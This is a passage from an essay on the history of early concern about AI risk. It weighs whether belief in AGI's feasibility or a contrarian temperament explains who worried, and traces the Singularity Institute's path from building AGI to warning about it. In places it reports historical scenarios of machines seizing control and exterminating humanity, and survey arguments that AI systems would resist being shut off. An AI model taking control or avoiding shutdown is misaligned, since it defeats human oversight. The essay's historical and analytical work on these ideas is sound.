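If only contrarians could see the danger, nearly everyone who saw it should have been a contrarian, but if believing AGI was feasible was enough, they should be about as contrarian as others who took thinking machines seriously. They included a sheep farmer, a famous novelist and two textbook writers. This is a fairly mixed group, which favours the feasibility explanation. The textbook writers, Russell and Norvig, are the best examples because few people have a more conventional standing in a field than those who write its main textbook.

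Many of the others were unconventional. Turing called his talk "a heretical theory". Wiener had publicly refused to share his work with the military after the Second World War, and Butler spent much of his later life quarrelling with both the Church and Darwin. But taking thinking machines seriously was itself eccentric in 1951, as believing in AGI still was in the 1990s, so the list can't separate temperament from belief. That would require comparing these writers with people who also expected thinking machines but saw no danger, and a timeline of warnings leaves those people out.

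A larger problem is that the discoveries were less independent than they look. When Turing predicted that machines would take control, he named his source as *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler developed his argument. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay, and the extropians read Vinge. When Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that the survival of man may depend on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", he was repeating the opening of Good's 1965 paper almost word for word. Even Theophrastus says that his ideas were flying about in the air "with other germs".

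The number of independent cases matters a great deal. Suppose each case is three times as likely under the feasibility explanation as under the temperament explanation (again a made-up figure). Six independent cases would multiply the odds in favour of the feasibility explanation by 3⁶, or 729. If the six came down to two separate lines of thought, they would multiply the odds by only 9.

There is still some evidence that people reached the idea independently. In 1966, Cade described a superhuman machine taking over national decisions, and the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*, in which a computer built amid the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union seizes control of the planet. The two may not have seen each other's work, although both were writing during the Cold War, when many people were thinking about superpowers and their computers. Borrowed ideas are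 also some evidence, because Turing had to find Butler's conclusion believable before he would repeat it, and most readers of *Erewhon* did not predict that machines would take control.

Muehlhauser told a commenter in 2012 that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in this old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, and that he found none. His circle may have worked out all the good ideas independently or inherited them. It would help to know which, but most of the people involved probably couldn't say.

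The other weakness is that most of these people wrote a few pages about the danger and moved on, rather than reorganising their lives around it. The feasibility explanation can account for this, because many of them thought the danger was remote. Butler spoke of "ages" and Theophrastus of "a thousand years or so". Good, by contrast, thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, and Vinge expected one within thirty years. Both men kept returning to the subject. Butler is an exception, since he returned to it too, in *Erewhon*.

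Good is also an awkward case for the feasibility explanation. He believed the machine was coming, saw that it might exterminate humanity, and asked for an association to study it. Nobody seems to have started one until the Singularity Institute, thirty years later. But he also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned similarly in 1988. He wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that we have "very little choice" about building them, because only a large and capable culture can survive asteroids and plagues. Believing AGI was feasible was enough for both men to notice a danger, but it did not make them want to slow its development.

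### Does expecting AGI soon justify the worry?

The comments on Gross's post turned into a long argument about what belief in AGI can support. A sceptic, whom others in the thread call Matthew, argued that if a novelist could foresee the core of the case for AI doom in a chapter from 1879, the technical details of modern AI can't be what convinces people that doom is likely. He thought it must be something more abstract, perhaps a feeling that artificial life is bad or dangerous by default.

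One commenter answered that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but the Wright brothers still had technical reasons for the same belief. Another separated the probability of doom from the probability of doom *given that AGI arrives soon*. A person can settle the conditional probability by general reasoning and still change the overall probability, because new evidence makes an early arrival more likely. This commenter wrote that the speed of progress is the main reason most people are worried.

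Matthew disagreed. He replied that it would have been reasonable all along to believe AGI would come eventually, and that nobody should think doom more probable merely because time is passing. He thought that if short timelines raise someone's estimate of doom, it must be because they expect AGI to come by a riskier method than a slower, more deliberate effort would have produced.

Matthew and his critic were partly talking about different quantities. The probability of an AI catastrophe by some date is the probability that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Suppose the second probability is 20%. If new evidence raises the chance of AGI within thirty years from 5% to 50%, the chance of a catastrophe by then rises from 1% to 10%. But if AGI is 90% likely to arrive eventually either way, and the 20% holds whenever it comes, the chance of a catastrophe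 *ever* happening is 18% both before and after the new evidence. So Matthew is right that an early date doesn't in itself make AGI more dangerous, and his critic is right that it makes the danger more pressing.

Urgency may matter most in explaining who worried early, since few people would change careers over something a thousand years away. But urgency only matters to people who already think AGI would be dangerous, so the explanation depends a good deal on how easily people come to think that. Matthew granted that it takes little evidence to believe that advanced AI *could* be dangerous, and compared this to the claim that large-scale human cloning could be. One of his opponents thought that general reasoning available in the nineteenth century could justify putting the risk above 5%, but not above 50%. This is good support for the feasibility explanation, because people on both sides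 agree that the mild form of the worry takes little evidence.

The founders of the early institutions held more than the mild form of this belief. If Matthew is right that a strong belief in doom comes from a dislike of artificial minds, then something besides believing AGI was feasible separated them from people who were merely interested. A commenter objected that the most worried people would fear a superior intelligence that had evolved on another planet for much the same reasons, because they worry about any highly capable mind that lacks the right values.

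### "Mostly not contingent"

A related argument under Bouchard's post in December 2025 was about why effective altruists came to care so much about AI. Bouchard largely blamed the influence of *Less Wrong*. David Mathers, who was in Oxford when the movement began, thought Nick Bostrom mattered more, because he knew the founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and his institute was down the corridor. Mathers recalled people there discussing AI as a serious candidate for the most important cause by 2014 at the latest.

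Another commenter, Linch, thought that such histories answer the question at the wrong level. Linch compared them to explaining why Google sells advertisements by describing how it bought the advertising company DoubleClick, when the better explanation is that the economics of internet search favour advertising. Linch wrote that effective altruists' beliefs about the probability and risk of AGI are likewise "mostly not contingent (as of the year 2025)", at least to within a factor of ten or so. Even if the movement had never encountered *Less Wrong* or Bostrom, Linch argued, its members would think AI important by now, because "anybody capable of reading graphs" can see how fast it is growing.

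Bouchard replied that people had made up some of the graphs and misread others. For example, Bouchard said people wrongly treat a well-known chart from the research group METR, which shows how long a task AI systems can complete, as a measure of progress towards AGI. Bouchard also defended the historical question. If someone asks how Laverne came to believe in evolution, "because it's true" is an answer of a sort, but "because she learned it in biology class" is a better one, and it doesn't imply that she is wrong.

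Bouchard is right about that, and the point also applies to the early worriers. Linch's claim is also specific to its time. By 2025 anyone could use an AI system and form an opinion, while in 2000 nothing comparable existed. Linch conceded that without those earlier influences people might now hold different views on questions such as how closely to work with AI companies, and that a movement that had ignored AI until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be more confused about it. So even if concern about AI was bound to spread eventually, that doesn't explain why certain people had it twenty years before the rest.

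Mathers's history supports one part of the argument. He pointed out that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* still allowed that AGI might be more than fifty years away, and cited an estimate of an 8% chance by 2036. Effective altruists were willing to devote substantial resources to AI risk well before they commonly thought AGI was imminent. They only needed to think it possible within a few decades, a much weaker belief than the confident forecasts that critics like Bouchard attack.

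A commenter called Denkenberger credited Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) rather than Bostrom or *Less Wrong*. In it, Kurzweil gave a planet in Earth's position "a better than even chance of making it through" its century of rapid growth in computing. He offered that as an optimist's estimate, but Denkenberger took it as a reason to start working on threats to human survival.

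## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart

The temperament and feasibility explanations can both be true, since a contrarian temperament may lead someone to believe in near-term AGI, and that belief may then lead her to worry. They differ only on whether the belief would alarm almost anyone who held it or mainly contrarians.

### Ways that temperament, belief and alarm could be connected

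People seem unlikely to worry about AI risk unless they believe AGI will happen. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences. Gates presented them with arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that thinking AGI will happen is "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when AGI was easier to dismiss, but that makes them more comparable to the early period.

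A defender of the temperament explanation can accept this result, because belief in AGI could be necessary for alarm without being sufficient. The feasibility explanation needs that belief to be nearly sufficient, so that most people who hold it become alarmed. Not all of them do. In a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he didn't share the Singularity Institute's alarm. One exception matters little to a claim about most people, and a believer can also stay calm for reasons unrelated to personality. For example, someone who expects AGI to be a tool has less reason to fear it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

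An intermediate cause lies between an earlier cause and its effect. For example, a contrarian on the extropians list in 1996 might disregard the experts' scorn, come to believe that AGI is near, and then worry for the same reasons as anyone else who believed it. Her temperament would have caused her worry by leading her to that belief, which would be the intermediate cause.

Two things can occur together because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together, which suggests a shared source. A person who loves startling ideas might likewise accept both that AGI is coming and that it will end the world, without either belief producing the other. Whatever gets researchers into higher-ranked universities may also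 encourage both opinions. In Gates's interviews, researchers at those universities were more likely to believe that AGI will happen (a rank correlation of about 0.27) and to find the arguments about risk valid (about 0.37), though Gates didn't correct these figures for the large number of comparisons.

If a contrarian temperament raises alarm about AI only by making people more likely to believe AGI is feasible, then contrarians who hold that belief should be no more likely to become alarmed than others who hold it. But if temperament causes both the belief and the alarm, and the belief itself has no effect on alarm, people of the same temperament should be equally alarmed whether or not they believe AGI is feasible.

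Correlations alone can't tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a survey found that contrarians were more alarmed than other people, but that the difference vanished among people with the same beliefs about AGI. Temperament could have led to belief, and belief to alarm. Or belief might have come first and produced both the alarm and the temperament, because years of defending AGI had taught people to ignore ridicule. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, explain that an intermediate cause and a common cause are statistically identical, and that researchers can distinguish them only on conceptual grounds.

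Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and suggested that unfamiliarity may explain much of their scepticism. But concerned people are also more likely to read about the subject. An experiment can sometimes separate cause from effect, and Field's survey included one. It randomly assigned each participant a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed with any of the passages. This is some evidence against the idea that exposure to the argument creates concern, though participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. An experiment run now also can't directly test whether believing AGI was feasible made people worry about it in 1998.

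### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, 1,000,000 people have enough technical education to follow the argument about AI risk, and 5% of them are contrarians.

In Case A, temperament affects only whether people believe in near-term AGI. It raises the share of believers from 0.05% among other people to 1% among contrarians. In both groups, 20% of believers become alarmed.

In Case B, temperament affects who becomes alarmed. Contrarians and non-contrarians are equally likely to believe in near-term AGI (0.1% of each group), but 60% of the contrarian believers become alarmed, compared with 2% of the other believers.

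| | Case A: contrarians | Case A: others | Case B: contrarians | Case B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50,000 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Believers | 500 | 475 | 50 | 950 |
| Alarm rate among believers | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2% |
| Alarmed people | 100 | 95 | 30 | 19 |
| Share of all alarmed people | 51% | 49% | 61% | 39% |

Contrarians make up 5% of the population but more than half of the alarmed people in both cases. A historian who showed that most early worriers were contrarians would therefore have no idea which case she was looking at. The reason is clearer in terms of odds:

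odds that an alarmed person is a contrarian = (contrarians ÷ others in the population) × (ratio of their belief rates) × (ratio of their alarm rates among believers)

In Case A this is 5/95 × 20 × 1, or about 1.05. In Case B it is 5/95 × 1 × 30, or about 1.58. Counting the alarmed people gives only the product of the two ratios. Contrarians who were four times as likely to believe, and five times as likely to become alarmed if they did, would make up 51% of the alarmed, as in Case A. To separate the ratios, the historian has to count the believers who were not alarmed.

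Temperament still matters a lot in Case A. If contrarians had been no readier than anyone else to believe in AGI, only 25 of them would have believed and only 5 would have become alarmed, reducing the total number of alarmed people from 195 to 100. In this case, a more conventional population would therefore have produced fewer worriers, even if belief has the same effect on everyone.

Case A doesn't fully support the feasibility explanation either, because 80% of believers stay calm. Equal alarm rates among contrarian and non-contrarian believers would show that a contrarian temperament doesn't turn belief into alarm. The rates would also have to be high to show that belief is usually enough.

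### The people who left no record

The example assumes that somebody can count everyone who became alarmed. In practice, historians mostly know about people who spoke publicly, and such people are probably not typical of those who share their opinions.

Research on whistleblowing gives some support to this. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* reviews studies of people's intentions to report wrongdoing. In three studies, people who dislike risk were less inclined to report it. People with a "proactive" personality were more inclined to report it in two studies, but another found no link with personality. Reporting a dishonest employer is different from predicting human extinction on a mailing list, the studies measured only intentions, and neither trait is quite the same as being contrarian. Still, fear of ridicule probably kept some people quiet about AI.

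Suppose that in Case A, 60% of the alarmed contrarians speak publicly but only 20% of the other alarmed people do. Then 60 contrarians and 19 others speak publicly, so contrarians make up 76% of the people who voice alarm. Temperament would seem to explain the alarm very well, even though people who believed AGI was feasible were equally likely to become alarmed whether or not they were contrarians.

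Looking only at people who spoke can also mislead in the opposite direction. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on quantum physics, gives the example of an imaginary Ivy College, which admits students for academic or athletic excellence and doesn't require both. The admissions policy alone creates a strong negative correlation between the two qualities among its students, because a student who is bad at sport must have got in by being good at academic work. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) study the general problem for yes-or-no variables in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*. Selecting people by an outcome that two things both influence creates a false association between those two things.

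Public speech may work like admission to Ivy College. A contrarian might speak about AGI because he enjoys an argument, and a more conventional person only because she is alarmed. Suppose that in Case A 60% of the calm contrarian believers also speak publicly, but only 5% of the other calm believers do. The known believers would be as follows:

- 300 contrarians, of whom 60 are alarmed (20%);
- 38 others, of whom 19 are alarmed (50%).

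A historian would conclude that conventional believers were much more easily alarmed than contrarian ones, when in fact 20% of each group was alarmed. Silence from calm conventional people would make the feasibility explanation look better supported than it is, and silence from alarmed ones would make the early worriers look more contrarian than they were.

A historian who compared only people who had published something about AGI would bias the comparison, because contrarian temperament and belief that AGI was feasible could both lead someone to publish. Mackinnon and Lueken (2021) warn researchers not to adjust for a variable that both of the things under study have caused, because doing so distorts the relation between them.

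A better method would find believers whether or not they had spoken out. Gates's random selection did this fairly well, and the interviewees heard the arguments from Gates, so they couldn't be unconcerned merely because the arguments were new to them. Large surveys also reach people who would never write a public warning. AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction irritated them. But that figure doesn't cover people who ignored the invitation. About 90% of those Field emailed didn't reply, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. None of these projects measured temperament, and all of them came years after the early period.

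### Three tests

Comparing alarm rates requires deciding what counts as alarm. AI Impacts reports that the median researcher in its 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. If a 5% estimate counts as alarm, at least half of those researchers were alarmed, though presumably most of them had not changed jobs over it. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

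Even people who put the risk well above 5% may not feel it strongly. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 forum post, is by someone who worked for an AI safety organisation and put the chance of doom at 5 to 15%, but didn't really believe that "the really crazy stuff" would happen until recent events.

The most useful definition of noticing AI risk, for this history, is probably that a person thought the danger was worth some of their own money or working time. Public warnings would be easier to count, but using them as the definition would bias the result towards outspoken people.

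With that definition, three tests bear on the dispute:

1. **Did believers of ordinary temperament become alarmed?** The feasibility explanation predicts that most of them did, and the temperament explanation that few did. With the invented rates, such a person is ten times as likely to become alarmed in Case A as in Case B (20% against 2%), so even a handful of examples would matter. They count for that much only if one finds the believers first and then checks whether they were alarmed. People who set out to build AGI are good candidates, because their work shows what they believed before they worried. The Singularity Institute is the obvious case, but its self-taught founder may not count as a person of ordinary temperament.

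2. **Did contrarian believers stay calm?** If a contrarian temperament turns belief into alarm, contrarians who expected AGI soon should rarely have been calm about it. But a crowd of calm contrarians would embarrass the feasibility explanation too, since they would also be believers whom belief had failed to alarm. What matters is whether they were calm more or less often than conventional believers.

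3. **Did alarm follow when belief spread?** Suppose that belief in near-term AGI reached 10% of the 950,000 people who aren't contrarians. At the alarm rate in Case A, 19,000 of them would become alarmed, and at the rate in Case B only 1,900. The difficulty is that as belief spreads, worrying also becomes more respectable. A person like Julia Wise, who took AI risk seriously once someone from her own circle did, might become alarmed at that point for social reasons, as the temperament explanation would predict. The order of events therefore matters. Conventional researchers who became convinced that AGI was near, and then worried before respected colleagues had said that they were worried, would be good evidence for the feasibility explanation. If they worried only afterwards, either explanation could be right.

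## How the Singularity Institute went from building AGI to warning about it

People who cite the Singularity Institute in support of the feasibility explanation usually say that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it to build AGI, thought harder about what he was building, and started warning people instead. This is broadly true but leaves out a long middle stage. Yudkowsky first wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, and then wanted to build it safely before someone else built it carelessly. The organisation did not officially ask everyone to stop until 2023.

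Most of the evidence about Yudkowsky's reasons comes from his autobiographical posts of September 2008, which are collected on Read the Sequences. He wrote them to teach lessons about clear thinking, so he had some reason to make his younger self look foolish. He also warned that memory is fallible and said that rereading his old work would be too painful. A few documents from the period he describes provide a partial check on his account.

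His views on three questions changed at different times:

| Period | Is AGI feasible? | Is it dangerous? | Who should build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | Yes, perhaps within decades | No, a superintelligence would be moral | Anyone, by any method that might work |
| 2000–2002 | Yes, and coding could start once there was money | Only in an unlikely case, which needed a fallback plan | His own institute, quickly |
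| Late 2002 to the 2010s | Yes, but he didn't yet know how to do it | Yes, unless the builders solved safety first | His institute or a similar group, once it knew how |
| 2023 onwards | Yes, and close enough to need an international halt | Yes, extremely | Nobody, until people understand far more |

### Any superintelligence, as fast as possible

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. At eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, but greater intelligence now seemed more important because it would produce nanotechnology along the way. Someone later objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, and asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He took the objection for denial. He reasoned that he had worked out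 his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it.

By 1997 he had turned this conviction into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He didn't know whether life has any meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, and building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. If life does have a meaning, humans had failed to discover it in 2,500 years of philosophy and needed a superintelligence to find it for them. With *p* as the probability that life has meaning, the calculation is:

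expected value of an action = *p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The last term is zero whatever anyone does, so he thought he could ignore it. His answer to people who said that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity was that they were claiming either that extinction was the right thing or that nothing was right, and in the second case they had no grounds for telling him not to build it.

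He later saw that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind clever enough to understand what is right would have to do it. He had not considered that human survival might matter a great deal to humans while nothing compelled a machine to care about it. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 90% chance that the superintelligence does the right thing, which is worth 100, and a 10% chance that it is indifferent and kills everyone, which is worth −1,000. The expected value of building it is then 90 − 100 = −10, so building nothing would be better.

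Yudkowsky also wanted AGI soon, because he worried that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity before a superintelligence existed to prevent it. Thinking about extinction had made Good and Moravec want AGI sooner too. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions needed to get there, and proposed founding an institution to do the work. Yudkowsky recalls wanting an open-source Manhattan Project that would try every promising approach at once.

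Yudkowsky had heard the central objection by December 1998. In a mailing-list message that month, he replied to Nick Bostrom, who had written that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral" and had pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked (Yudkowsky, 1998). Bostrom was answering an earlier message in which Yudkowsky admitted that if the beings that came after the singularity weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". So Yudkowsky could already see what would follow if his theory was wrong, but he took years longer to doubt it.

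### A small flaw in the theory

The records differ slightly on the Institute's purpose when it opened in July 2000. On its early tax forms, the Institute gave its mission as creating a "Friendly", self-improving AI. In its 2024 history, it described the original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Both could be accurate, because the Institute began to doubt that assumption in the year it was founded.

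Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first, modest doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. By his own premises, nobody had to respect that preference, since nothing is right or wrong in a meaningless world. But people who held it would have a reason to support a rival project that did respect it, which contradicted his belief that nobody could have a legitimate conflict of interest over building a superintelligence. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would presumably rather stay alive. It seemed wrong to him to take Atkins's money for something Atkins might regret supporting.

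Yudkowsky says he could easily have dismissed this, but pursued it because he was a perfectionist and wanted to fix an otherwise airtight theory. He began to ask how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality in case it didn't discover one by pure logic. His work on Friendly AI began as a patch for a problem he considered minor.

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky's 2008 retrospective, says that in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he published in 2001, sounds more worried. It asks whether an AI at or beyond the human level would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and describes the design features required to make it benevolent, which implies that benevolence doesn't come automatically with intelligence. In 2008 he may have exaggerated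 his earlier complacency, or in 2001 he may have written more cautiously than he felt.

His strategy changed very little in either case. He gave up the open-source plan, but he still expected the Institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money, and he kept repeating the standard arguments against government control of new technologies. He blames this on having changed his mind gradually. He could admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, and later a 20% chance, so no single shock was ever large enough to make him rethink the whole plan.

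### The visit to Webmind

Ben Goertzel remembers a more cautious Yudkowsky from the same period. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he describes Yudkowsky's visit in 2000 to Webmind, Goertzel's New York company, which was trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. Goertzel says Yudkowsky came to convince the company "to maybe stop", or at least to think very hard about safety and about making AGI good for everyone. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create AGI.

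If Goertzel is right, Yudkowsky was asking another company to stop about two years before he saw any need to stop his own work. It is easy to believe that he asked the company to think about safety, because he had begun working on Friendly AI and recalls trying to persuade individual AGI developers to take it into account before he gave up the effort. The request to stop is harder to reconcile with his statement that in 2001 he still favoured full-speed development and open sharing of research. He might have wanted a rival to wait while he went ahead, which is roughly what Goertzel suspects, or he might have been less consistent than he later remembered.

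Goertzel was writing about 25 years later, in a hostile response to a book Yudkowsky had co-written, and he hedged the claim with "maybe". He also seems to have misremembered at least one other date. He now places his time as the Institute's head of research in the early 2000s, but in his 2010 essay for IEET he said he took the title when the Institute was helping to fund his project, and dated that funding to 2008. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) remembers being on a mailing list with both men in the late 1990s, which is evidence that they knew each other but not that the conversation took place. Yudkowsky probably did ask Webmind to take safety seriously, but the visit is weak evidence that he opposed other people's AGI projects as early as 2000.

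### "I knew I had to stop"

The real break came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes realising that his 1997 proposals, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, would have killed everyone. He credits an insight into optimisation, the process by which a mind steers events towards some outcomes over others. Thinking of an AI this way, he saw that people would be happy with very few of the goals it might have. A programmer could still give it the wrong goals despite meaning well or being more skilled than rivals.

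Yudkowsky had accepted the possibility of failure before that, but he says he hadn't felt it. He compares himself to a teenager who agrees that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt. Even after he began work on Friendly AI, he believed deep down that if humanity survived long enough to have an intelligence explosion, it would turn out well.

By stopping, he meant admitting that he wasn't ready to write code. He still intended to build an AGI. On 9 December 2002, around the time of the change, he wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. But he thought this would take at least $100 million a year and a way around the FDA, and computers were getting faster in the meantime. He said this was why the Institute had "for Artificial Intelligence" in its name. According to the organisation's history, it shifted its focus to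 safety in about 2003.

### Safety first, but still building

For at least the next decade the Institute warned about AGI while hoping to create it. Several AGI researchers questioned this combination in early comments on Yudkowsky's (2008) post about his folly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, summarised the strategy as finding an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem before building a powerful AGI. He thought it would fail because Yudkowsky would probably miss important problems without a concrete design to study. He also thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so another group would build one first and Yudkowsky's work would make no difference.

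Yudkowsky replied that the two tasks couldn't be separated, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". On this view, research on Friendly AI was research on AGI that excluded the unsafe designs. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, added that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg answered that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods was still unlikely to finish first, and a third commenter concluded that in that case "we're all doomed".

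In 2008, according to Goertzel's essay for IEET, the Institute and his company provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The Institute did this even though Yudkowsky had decided about six years earlier that nobody should go ahead without understanding how to make AGI safe. The relationship faded when Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as head of the Institute, and by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical AGI work. By then some readers influenced by the Institute were telling Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One compared continuing without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust, though Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection to the Institute.

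In early 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had handed its annual conference to Singularity University and moved its training in clear thinking to a separate organisation, which left it with research. That year it published a book of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over how quickly an AI could improve itself. The foreword introduced Yudkowsky as an "AI theorist".

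The institute hadn't given up on building AGI. Its revised 2013 bylaws listed among its purposes research, raising awareness, advising others and, "as necessary", creating a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who still ran the organisation, called the wording a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. He hoped MIRI would never need to attempt it, while Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI, or a group very like it, would build Friendly AI.

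### How long did it mean to build one itself?

Former insiders and critics still disagree about how long this plan lasted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who says he was arguing against it as early as 2004, replied on *Less Wrong* to a post about strategic mistakes in AI safety. The post described Holden Karnofsky as misled about AGI for eight years, but mainly blamed him for making a very similar mistake immediately afterwards. Dai objected that MIRI had spent about as long planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He added that if Open Philanthropy, the large funder that grew out of GiveWell, had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt.

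The post's author asked Dai how he knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to the plan MIRI had stated around 2013, and said he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also said that a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. He conceded that the goal had changed by then. MIRI had originally imagined a "sovereign", a superintelligence that would look after humanity's long-term future, but around 2016 it was moving towards a more limited AGI that would carry out one decisive task, such as preventing anyone else from creating a dangerous AI.

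The author suspected Dai of overstating how much of MIRI's strategy was to build AGI itself, and several readers also marked their disagreement with Dai. The author also thought the plan would have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to develop a theory of how intelligent agents work, and nobody would have built anything without that theory. In a second exchange, another researcher agreed that there had been a plan in about 2004 to build a sovereign AI, but by the time he entered the field, he thought of it mainly as a test case for thought experiments.

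Dai has the better evidence on whether the plan existed. The bylaws show that building an AGI was still an option in 2013, and MIRI's 2017 strategy still involved some suitably careful group building a minimal, safe one. His evidence for a push in 2016 is much weaker, because it rests on his memory of one former employee's remark. The others reasonably argue that people who intend to build something once they understand it may never build it.

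MIRI's leaders reported in 2020 that their most promising research had made little progress, and in 2023 they put policy and public communication first, with the main aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case to the public. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a recent debate about the book between Yudkowsky and three transhumanists, who disagreed radically with him about the future of AI.

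Goertzel complains that Yudkowsky has gone back and forth for decades between claiming that only he can build a safe AGI and claiming that anyone who builds one will kill everyone. Judging by the dates, his position seems instead to have changed slowly, with a long period in which he believed something close to both. In its early period, the Institute never asked the world to give up AGI. It warned against building AGI without solving safety first, and it hoped to solve safety itself.

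### Six years between belief and alarm

The case gives the feasibility explanation some support, because Yudkowsky had reason to avoid concluding that his project might kill everyone, and such conclusions are usually more credible than convenient ones. By the end of 2000 he had a funder, an organisation and a published plan, all of which depended on building AGI being a good idea. He also says that he lost status among AGI researchers by admitting he wasn't ready to code, since they gave people credit for having programmers at work, or at least for being ready to hire some.

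But his losses were limited. He kept his organisation, and his role in it arguably became more important, since the world now depended on somebody solving a problem few others were working on. He seems to have been aware of the temptation to flatter himself, because he says he refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world.

The delay is harder to explain if people noticed AI risk because they believed AGI was feasible. Yudkowsky became committed to AGI in 1996, first saw a flaw in his reasons in 2000, and became really alarmed in late 2002, about six years after he committed to AGI and four years after Bostrom's objection. Even if he counts as having noticed the risk when he began to work full time on AI morality, in 2000 or 2001, it took him four years or more, although he thought about AGI constantly and had heard the objection clearly stated.

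A defender of the feasibility explanation can reply that Yudkowsky was slow to see the danger because he held an unusual theory. The explanation assumes that people who believe AGI is feasible will accept that the makers of a superintelligence may fail to give it the right aims. Yudkowsky thought it would find the right aims by itself, so that possibility didn't matter to him. Somebody without such an elaborate theory of morality might have noticed the problem sooner. The critic who told him that being intelligent isn't the same as being a good person saw it immediately, apparently through ordinary common sense. Yudkowsky says that his skill at refuting other people's arguments helped him keep his own position, because he never examined it as harshly as theirs. His cleverness and independence may therefore have delayed him.

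What changed his mind suggests a modified version of the feasibility explanation, in which believing AGI is feasible may lead to alarm mainly among people who try to specify what goals an AGI should have. He had believed AGI was feasible the whole time, so that belief alone can't explain why he became alarmed in 2002 and not in 1997. But it gave him a reason to spend two years on the details of how an AI's goals would work, and he thinks this practice mattered more than his reasons for starting it.

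By Yudkowsky's account, few people working on AGI did try. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, another of the 2008 posts, he describes meeting the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation, who had better credentials and more experience than he did but was rushing to write code like nearly everyone else in the field. Yudkowsky comments that in a universe that made sense, the enormous effects of AGI would govern everything about how people studied it. The feasibility explanation predicts something close to this, and Yudkowsky was saying that it hadn't happened. He was not a neutral judge of his rivals, however, and Goertzel objected in the comments on the earlier post that many academics were already doing theoretical AI research without rushing to build anything, though he allowed that their motives differed from Yudkowsky's.

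### The founder's temperament

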